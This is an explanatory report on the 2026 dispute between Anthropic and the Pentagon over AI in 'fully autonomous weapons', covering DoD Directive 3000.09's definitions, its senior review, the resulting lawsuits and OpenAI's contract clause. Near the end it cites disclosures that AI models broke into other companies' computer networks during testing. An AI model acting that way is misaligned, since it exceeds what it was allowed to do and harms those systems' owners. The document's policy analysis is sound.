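# What "fully autonomous weapons" means in Anthropic's and OpenAI's Pentagon red lines

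## The February 2026 dispute and the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks out and attacks its own targets after somebody has switched it on. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, use its AI model, Claude, in "fully autonomous weapons", and President Donald Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products. That month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a Pentagon contract with its own, differently worded limit on such weapons. The Pentagon already had a definition of an autonomous weapon in a policy document, DoD Directive 3000.09, which does not use the term "fully autonomous".

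### From the July 2025 contracts to the orders of 27 February

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, a type of software trained on large amounts of text. It can answer questions, analyse documents and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, reports that by early 2026 Claude was the only AI model in use across a number of classified Pentagon systems.

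Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and what the court papers call lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon typed into the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept use for "all lawful purposes", a contract term that gives the supplier no say over any use the law allows. The court papers word the term as "all lawful uses". A January 2026 memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which made the term compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services, words it as "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

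The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the final week. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On the 26th Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men issued their orders on social media. OpenAI announced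 its own Pentagon deal within hours.

### Two lawsuits under two statutes

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic filed a separate case over each on 9 March, and the cases have had different results.

The California case concerns the government's use of 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the two orders of 27 February. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, had denied it due process, and had gone beyond what the statute allows. She rejected one claim, that the president had acted outside his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and nobody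 disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

The Washington case concerns the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas found in his opinion that Hegseth had acted within his statutory and constitutional authority. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the latest reports,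 Anthropic remains under this designation, though it has won its case against the other one.

A Congressional Research Service briefing, last updated on 21 April, wrongly describes the D.C. Circuit's April decision as "undoing" the California injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the April order concerned the § 4713 designation, whereas the California injunction concerned the other designation. Appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. The government did appeal there, without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August Judge Lin wrote that her injunction had been in force for more than five months and that the government had been complying with it. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, was more accurate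 when it reported in April that the D.C. Circuit's decision left "at least part" of the designation in place.

Judge Lin's reasoning does not depend on the meaning of "lethal autonomous warfare", because it rests on free speech, due process and procurement law. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon in its directive.

### The directive's definitions

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a Department of Defense policy, not a statute. It binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, but places no duties on AI companies. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the January 2023 version, which was in force when the dispute began and is now subject to an order for an update. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities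 Policy Office, described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*.

The definitions depend on who or what selects targets once the weapon is active. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that "can select and engage targets" after somebody has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

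The classification depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of target does not count, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. If an officer sees six tanks moving in column on a drone's video feed and launches a salvo of guided munitions at that column, the munitions are semi-autonomous even if they determine which of them hits which tank, because the officer picked the group. If the officer instead sends the same munitions to patrol a valley for an hour and destroy any tank of that model they find, the directive treats them as an autonomous weapon. The officer has chosen the valley, the hour and the model, but has only described a target, which the weapon will then select.

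The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. A weapon in it may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end of its flight, as long as the operator decides which targets or groups to engage. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. The directive relies on tactics and procedure for these missiles, so the crew must fire them in a way that ensures, as far as possible, that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

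A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. On a straightforward reading, the same missile could be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a ship they have located, and autonomous when they fire it into a stretch of sea where they only expect ships. The directive addresses this by requiring commanders to use each system in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and by classing a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval.

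Artificial intelligence is not part of any of these definitions. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that autonomous weapon systems are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence". A weapon with a crude sensor and a fixed rule for firing can be autonomous, while one that relies heavily on machine learning can be semi-autonomous if a person still selects its targets. The directive also covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and both kinetic force, such as a shell, and non-kinetic force, such as a jammer.

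### Supervised weapons and the language of the loop

Most public discussion of these weapons uses different terms, based on a person's role in a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each target. A human on the loop can only stop the weapon, and a human out of the loop does neither. These phrases don't appear in the directive, but the Congressional Research Service matches them to the directive's categories, roughly as follows.

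| The directive's category | Who selects the target | The operator's role after activation | Common shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; with some missiles, none after launch | Human in the loop |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | Can step in and end an engagement | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision (the directive has no separate name for it) | The weapon | No assured means of stopping an engagement | Human out of the loop |

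"In the loop" and "semi-autonomous" do not match exactly. The first term suggests that a person approves each target, but the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can approve a whole formation with a single decision.

The briefing also contains a more serious error. It equates autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop or full autonomy" and describes the directive as contrasting these with weapons under human supervision. In fact, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes operator-supervised systems, because even though an operator can override them, they too can select and engage targets with no further input after activation.

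It makes sense to draw the line between semi-autonomous and supervised weapons because they behave differently if the operator looks away at the wrong moment or the enemy jams the radio link. A supervised weapon keeps selecting targets and firing, since it needs no permission, while a semi-autonomous weapon has nothing to attack if nobody has selected a target. Supervision is a safeguard, possibly a very good one, but how good depends on whether a person notices a mistake in time and can still act on it.

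"Fully autonomous" could mean every weapon the directive calls autonomous, including supervised ones, or only those in the bottom row of the table. A promise to keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons covers supervised weapons only under the first meaning. The directive can't settle which meaning a company intends, because the phrase is not one of its terms.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes seven categories. Several are unsurprising: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand to the target (the directive's examples are laser-guided and wire-guided ones), unexploded ordnance, and unarmed platforms, however autonomous. It also excludes mines, which is more surprising because a mine goes off without any further decision by a person, and that sounds a lot like selecting and engaging a target without intervention.

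Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. A software agent that chose and attacked computer networks would need no approval under the directive, however serious the results. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic's terms as of January 2026 allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in offensive cyber operations.

The last exclusion, for systems "that are not weapon systems", matters most for a language model. Armed forces use decision support systems, software that helps people find, rank or choose targets but does not fire anything. The directive does not cover such a program if it is separate from any weapon, even if its suggestions influence every strike that follows. The boundary between a weapon system and a separate program is harder to determine. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers the reader to the Pentagon's dictionary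 of military terms. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon system.

### The senior review

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system at two separate points, unless the system falls under one of a few exemptions. The directive's term for this process is "senior review."

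The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve before "formal development". Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael negotiated with Amodei over Anthropic's red lines and wrote the memorandum justifying the supply chain designation.

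The two trigger points, formal development and fielding, are not defined equally strictly. For a major acquisition programme, formal development starts at Milestone B. For anything smaller, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Research and early prototypes can therefore get quite far before any of the three officials has to review them. Fielding is harder to avoid because it covers putting a weapon into operational use, or making it available for such use, however the Pentagon acquired it. This includes prototypes in operational use, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

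The service or agency that wants the weapon sends a request to the under secretary for policy. The senior officials who review the request make the decision, with support from a working group whose members come from the acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. Horowitz said the group's job was to "put the paper package together."

Before development they look at the design and the plans. They must verify that:

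- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and will otherwise break off or go back to the operator;
- the design and the way the military means to use the weapon take account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
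- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep down the chance and the consequences of failure;
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who reacts;
- there are plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, if the system has AI in it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The review before fielding covers many of the same points as the earlier one, but reviewers now need results. Testing must have assessed the system under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Operators must have adequate training and an interface that is easy to understand, shows the system's status and gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could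 cause failures. The full legal review must be complete.

A new version of an approved weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Replacing the software that picks the targets could therefore require repeating both stages, even if the airframe and warhead were unchanged. An existing non-autonomous weapon that is made autonomous must also go through both stages.

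There are four exemptions, and they are narrower than they may look:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which people intend them to work as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with personnel in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
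3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

None of the three exemptions for autonomous weapons covers a weapon that selects people as targets. They also don't cover a lethal weapon that is used offensively and chooses its own targets, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A supervised lethal weapon is exempt only if it is used for defence and against materiel targets. Exempt systems still go through ordinary acquisition, testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of why each one is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

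For weapons that are not exempt, any of the four officials who take part in the review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The one-sentence provision does not define urgency, set a time limit, or require the review to be carried out afterwards. As worded, though, the waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's general rules on testing and human judgment are in other paragraphs and would still apply.

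### Why the directive bans no weapon and does not require a human in the loop

"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said when it came out, and the text supports this. Even a weapon that hunts people with no operator able to stop it could be approved. It would qualify for no exemption, so it would go to the three officials, who could approve it if they were satisfied on every point of the review. If they refused, the service could not develop or field that system, but the refusal would not create a rule against the type. The law of war binds the Pentagon throughout, and the legal review could stop a weapon that would be unlawful, but that prohibition would come from the law, not the directive.

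All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the requirement people most often mistake for a ban, but it doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. It applies to autonomous weapon systems, which by definition can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If appropriate judgment meant approving every target, every autonomous weapon would fail the test, so the senior review would be pointless and the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons would make no sense.

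According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. In the case of the munitions in the valley, an officer might well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment without ever seeing the tank that the weapon destroyed, if she had studied the ground, satisfied herself that there were no civilians on the road, set the time limit and chosen the model of tank to target.

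The directive does not define the phrase in its glossary or give a scale for what is "appropriate," so the reviewers decide for each weapon what level is enough. This makes the standard flexible, since a gun defending a ship against missiles and a munition loitering over a town presumably call for different levels. But two officials could apply the standard in good faith and disagree, with little in the text to show which was right.

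Some of the surrounding requirements give the judgment standard more substance. The Pentagon's "governable" AI principle requires that it be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This comes closer to human control than anything in the judgment standard. But a system could meet this principle without a person approving its targets or supervising it in the directive's sense, which requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

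A weapon built around a language model could have trouble meeting the directive's requirement that technologies be appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Michael complained in his memorandum on Anthropic that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box", and Judge Lin records the government's concession that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other black-box AI model. It is not obvious how the reviewers would reconcile such a model with the transparency requirement, though the word "appropriate" would give them some room.

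Directive 3000.09 requires officials to reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging a target. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures. In February 2026, Anthropic objected that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Under the directive, Pentagon officials decide whether a system is reliable enough, through testing and the senior review.

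## Anthropic's position: no fully autonomous weapons with today's models

Anthropic sells Claude on the condition that nobody uses it in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei explained this condition most fully in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published the day before the Pentagon's deadline. The statement defines these weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected to powering them with today's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic's.

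Partly autonomous weapons fall outside the ban. Amodei called them "vital to the defense of democracy" and gave those used in Ukraine as his example, but he didn't name a specific weapon or say what makes a weapon only partly autonomous. A day later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he described the weapons he objected to as those that "fire without any human involvement". He also said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted and that, to his knowledge, nobody in the military had yet run into either of Anthropic's two limits.

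Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on research and development to make these systems more reliable. He told CBS News that Anthropic would help prototype them "in a sandbox", a closed test environment, but that the Pentagon was not interested unless it could use the technology without limits from the start. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with him, also wanted an AI company's help in developing autonomy. According to The Republic, Michael was looking for "a reliable, steady partner" and came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. If both men are right about their own aims, they disagreed less about whether to do the research than about what limits should apply during it.

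Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not waive at its own discretion. Amodei told CBS News that the Pentagon once sent contract language that seemed to accept both of his limits but added qualifiers such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". He did not consider this a concession.

### Reliability

Anthropic argues mainly that current models make too many mistakes. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, gives the technical grounds. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution rather than following fixed rules, so it can answer the same prompt in two different ways. It also sometimes states false information with confidence. Amodei said that such errors in a weapon could kill a civilian or cause an attack on American troops.

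According to the complaint, Anthropic has neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. That is a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, but it also means Anthropic cannot say how often Claude would choose the wrong target. When Amodei told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough", he was drawing on general experience of how models behave. He may well have been right, but he had no test of Claude as a weapon to cite.

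Some outside evidence loosely supports this position. In a nuclear war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all quickly favoured launching warheads, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report. The result is worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice in a crisis, but it is weak evidence about targeting, because deciding whether to use nuclear weapons is a different task from telling a tank from a bus, or a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting.

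The reliability argument also applies to uses that Anthropic allows. Four organisations made this point in a March brief to the California court that supported neither side. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) summarises the brief as saying that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger to civilians from the Pentagon's semi-autonomous use of AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

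If Claude might mistake a school for a barracks while controlling a weapon, it might make the same mistake while drawing up a list of targets. Anthropic could reply that an officer can catch the mistake on the list. I think this is a real difference, but its size depends on how well the officer can check the list, and the red line does not require that she have the time or information to do so.

### What would show that a model is reliable enough

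Under the reliability argument, the ban should end once models are good enough. Anthropic's lawyers wrote that Claude cannot do the job responsibly "at least at present", and Amodei told CBS News that the company is "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". But Anthropic has not named an error rate, a test or a date. The nearest thing to a standard is Amodei's remark that these weapons cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. Since troops also make mistakes, he presumably does not expect perfection.

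Even a modest reliability standard would take a lot of testing to verify. Suppose engineers ran 3,000 realistic engagements and the model made no mistakes. By a statistical rule of thumb, they could be about 95% confident that its true error rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided real combat resembled the tests. Amodei has talked of an army of 10 million drones. If each attacked once at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, they would hit about 10,000 wrong targets. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so an enemy who found a way to fool one drone could probably fool many.

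Someone would also have to judge the results. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably", but the directive assigns that job to Pentagon testers and reviewers. The joint research he proposed could have produced evidence that both sides accepted. Without that research, Anthropic can keep saying that nobody has shown Claude to be reliable enough, and the Pentagon can reply that Anthropic hasn't said what would count as reliable enough.

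### The power to refuse an order

Amodei's other objection would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake. He told CBS News that the issue is "who is holding the button and who can say no". In the interview summarised in *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, he argued that soldiers generally follow orders but would refuse truly unconscionable ones. Anyone who wants to use an army for a massacre, or against their own country, needs a great many people to cooperate. If one person or a small group could command 10 million drones, they would no longer need that cooperation.

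He makes this argument much more clearly in his interviews than in his written statement. In the statement, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons need "proper oversight" and guardrails "which don't exist today", but he tied this to the judgment that troops exercise, which could be read as another point about reliability. In the interviews, his point is about power. Better technology does not resolve that concern and could make it worse, because a drone that works perfectly will carry out an atrocity more dependably than one that often fails.

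This reason for the ban would apply until another check replaced soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Amodei asked for a conversation about accountability and said that Congress should set the rules in the long run, but he did not propose any. Congress could, for example, limit how many armed drones one commander may control, or require officers in separate chains of command to authorise their release.

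Another possibility is to train the model itself to refuse unlawful orders. Claude already declines some requests, though Anthropic says the version for national security customers declines fewer. A model might in principle refuse to fire on a crowd, but the company that trained it would have shaped that refusal, and the Pentagon objects to that kind of influence. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he feared Anthropic might "put a guardrail in to prevent an operation from happening", which he called "incredibly scary". A machine probably could not provide the check that Amodei wants unless somebody outside the chain of command had a say in when it refuses.

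The argument about power also fits Anthropic's definition poorly. The definition covers a single autonomous torpedo, which hardly concentrates power. If 10,000 drones choose their own targets while one officer watches with a stop button, that concentrates a great deal of power, but the definition may not cover it because a human is still involved. If the main worry is that too few people could command too much force, the number of weapons per person matters at least as much as whether anyone is watching.

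### The missile-defence exchange

During the negotiations, Michael tested Anthropic's limits by posing hypothetical attacks. The best known involved missiles flying towards the United States, and the two sides give incompatible accounts of how Amodei answered.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and dated it to early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were on their way and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's side said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said "every iteration of our proposed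 contract language" would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

Three days later, The Washington Post reported a version involving an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. A defence official described Amodei's answer as an invitation to call the company and work it out. Anthropic again denied it, and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

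In his own account, given to Pirate Wires in March, Michael described a scenario in which hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to act, too little for a human. He said Anthropic's team replied that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In his second scenario, hundreds of drones attack a military base while people there are asleep, and an AI-run defence system shoots them down with a laser. He said Anthropic granted an exception for that one and was also open to automation in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some interceptors in orbit.

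So even on Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to allow automated defence against missiles and drones. The dispute is over whether it offered this in advance and in writing, or only case by case. Drafts of the contract would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the meeting, and they could prove or disprove the claim by Anthropic's spokesman. That claim fits what Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February, when Amodei repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. But Anthropic could have made a general promise in contract language and still given a clumsy answer to a sudden question in a meeting. On 5 March, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. Wanting a phone call during a missile attack would conflict with that, because the call would involve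 Anthropic in an operational decision, but he wrote this after the accusation had become public.

Michael's broader complaint applies whoever is right about the phone call. He told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need. A ban with a list of exceptions does have this weakness, because any use nobody thought of stays prohibited until the two sides renegotiate.

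An exception for missile defence is consistent with both of Amodei's reasons for the ban. An incoming missile is much easier to identify than a fighter among civilians, although a mistake could still bring down an airliner. And nobody can seize power with interceptors that only shoot at missiles.

### Whether the ban covers supervised weapons

The directive counts a supervised weapon as autonomous. Such a weapon is also "fully autonomous" under some of Anthropic's descriptions but not others.

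| Anthropic's words | Where they appear | Would they cover a supervised weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| "take humans out of the loop entirely" | Amodei, statement of 26 February | Probably not, since the supervisor still has a role |
| "fire without any human involvement" | CBS News interview, 27 February | Probably not, for the same reason |
| No "human soldiers to make the decisions about who to target" | CBS News interview, 27 February | Yes, since the weapon makes those decisions |
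| "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" | Anthropic, complaint of 9 March | No, if being able to stop the weapon counts as oversight |
| "lethal autonomous warfare", with no qualification | Anthropic, complaint of 9 March | Yes, if "autonomous" has the directive's meaning |

The narrower reading seems better to me. The word "entirely" in Amodei's definition would be odd if he meant to include weapons with a human supervisor. The complaint, which lawyers drafted carefully, repeatedly adds "without human oversight" when describing what Claude cannot do. If this reading is right, the Pentagon could put Claude in a weapon that picks its own human targets, as long as somebody was watching and could stop it.

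The missile-defence exception is some evidence for the broader reading. Crews usually supervise the automated systems that defend ships and bases, so many of these systems would have needed no exception if Anthropic's ban never covered supervised weapons. But Michael's scenarios left no time for a human to act, so the supervision might have been in name only. Anthropic may also have offered the exception just to remove doubt.

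The phrase "human oversight" leaves open whether the supervisor can intervene effectively. An officer who watches one drone and has a minute to stop each attack is exercising oversight, but an officer with 90 seconds and several hundred incoming drones may be unable to do anything useful, even with a stop button. None of Anthropic's descriptions sets a minimum time, limits the number of weapons per person or requires the supervisor to understand what the weapon is about to do. The directive's definition of supervision is stricter on this point because it requires that the operator be able to intervene in time.

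If "any human involvement" were enough to keep a weapon from being fully autonomous, the ban would cover hardly any weapons, because somebody always decides to launch them. An officer who sends munitions into a valley to hunt tanks, for example, would count as involved. Amodei must have meant involvement after launch, or in the choice of each target, but he did not specify which. Press descriptions can blur this further. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes Anthropic as insisting on a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, a requirement the officer would arguably satisfy too.

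### Research and the rule against designing weapons

Anthropic objects to the Pentagon using Claude in fully autonomous weapons before they are ready, but not to all work on such weapons, as Amodei's offer of joint research shows. He did not say where research ends. A test on a closed range is presumably research, and a strike in a war is not, but the Pentagon often tries out prototypes in real operations. The directive treats operational use of a prototype as fielding. Anthropic could sensibly adopt the same boundary, but it has not said that it does.

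The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three other AI companies included language about refining their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", according to The Intercept, which obtained the agreements through a lawsuit. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The language shows that Anthropic was prepared to work on military autonomy, but not that it broke its own rule, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon and could be, for example, a drone that carries supplies.

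Anthropic's usage policy, which applies to its ordinary customers, separately forbids "designing weapons or delivery processes for the deployment of weapons", as Anthropic describes it in the complaint. The rule applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so an engineer would break it by asking Claude to help design either an ordinary rifle or a fully autonomous drone. Read literally, it would prohibit much of the research that Amodei offered to do.

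The rule probably does not apply to the Pentagon in that form. Anthropic says it places fewer restrictions on military customers than on civilian ones, and a government addendum allows some uses that the general policy forbids. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, on a 2024 partnership to sell Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, quotes terms under which Anthropic would adjust its restrictions to an agency's "mission and legal authorities". Michael still found the terms he inherited far too strict. He told Pirate Wires that they ran to 25 pages and ruled out even planning missile and bomb strikes.

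By February 2026, Anthropic had offered to drop nearly all of its restrictions on national security use. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company supports all lawful national security uses "aside from the two narrow exceptions". Weapons design is not one of those exceptions, so under the terms Anthropic proposed, Pentagon engineers could apparently have used Claude to help design a missile.

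It is less clear whether they could have used Claude to write the targeting software for a fully autonomous drone. The finished drone would fly without Claude, so Claude would not "power" it in the sense of Amodei's statement. But the complaint also objects to uses of Claude that "enable" the Pentagon to "field weapons systems that may kill without human oversight", and writing the software would plausibly do that. Both of Amodei's reasons would apply here too, since Claude's code could contain mistakes and the drone would be no more able to refuse an order than one powered by Claude.

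### Anthropic's line since February 2026

Anthropic seems to have kept the same two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, throughout the dispute. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, reported on emails between Amodei and Michael that had come out in one of the lawsuits, and found Amodei's position on both issues consistent. In September, The Intercept still described the companies as maintaining their red lines. Anthropic's S-1, which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These risk factors warn investors about what could go wrong and do not set the terms on which customers may use Claude.

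The models have changed much more than the policy. When Anthropic filed its complaint, its newest models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, and it has since released considerably more capable ones. Amodei's claim was about "today" and the complaint's was about "at present", so neither automatically applies to the newer models. Anthropic would need to reassess, preferably with the tests it had not done in March.

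More capable models are not necessarily reliable enough for weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed The Intercept to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. Breaking into a network takes considerable skill, but for a weapon it matters just as much that the model attacks only what its operators intend.

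## OpenAI's position: a broad stated red line and a conditional contract clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post of 28 February, gives two versions of the company's limit on autonomous weapons. The first is one of three red lines for OpenAI's work with the Pentagon: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The second is in the contract from the day before, which the post quotes. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bans using them "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

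OpenAI's stated red line has no exceptions. If "autonomous" has the directive's meaning, the red line covers even a supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which Anthropic was willing to allow. The contract clause prohibits a use only if some other rule requires human control.

The clause matters more than the blog post's red line because the Pentagon agreed only to the contract, unless an unpublished part of the contract repeats the red line. OpenAI's statements suggest that it does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff heard on 27 February that the government was willing to put the red lines in the contract. In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they "are included in our agreement". But the blog post introduces the published clause as "the relevant language", which suggests that there is no other. Critics were also calling the clause weak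 within days, so OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to publish a flat ban if it had one.

The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that neither side was releasing the contract. A version dated 27 February, which The Intercept later obtained, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The contract could therefore contain a stronger provision, but nobody has produced one.

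### The clause phrase by phrase

The contract clause uses the word "independently", which does not appear in the red line and is not defined in the published part of the contract. The word most naturally means that no person makes or approves the decision. A model that suggests a target to an officer, who then orders the attack, is not directing the weapon independently. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that picks targets while an officer watches with a stop button, because the officer can intervene but has not chosen anything. The red line does cover that case.

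"Direct" presumably covers choosing a target or ordering a weapon to attack it. It is less clear whether it covers planning a drone's route, or dividing an area among 50 drones that then find their own targets. Neither version covers a model that only lists targets for pilots to bomb, because no autonomous weapon is involved.

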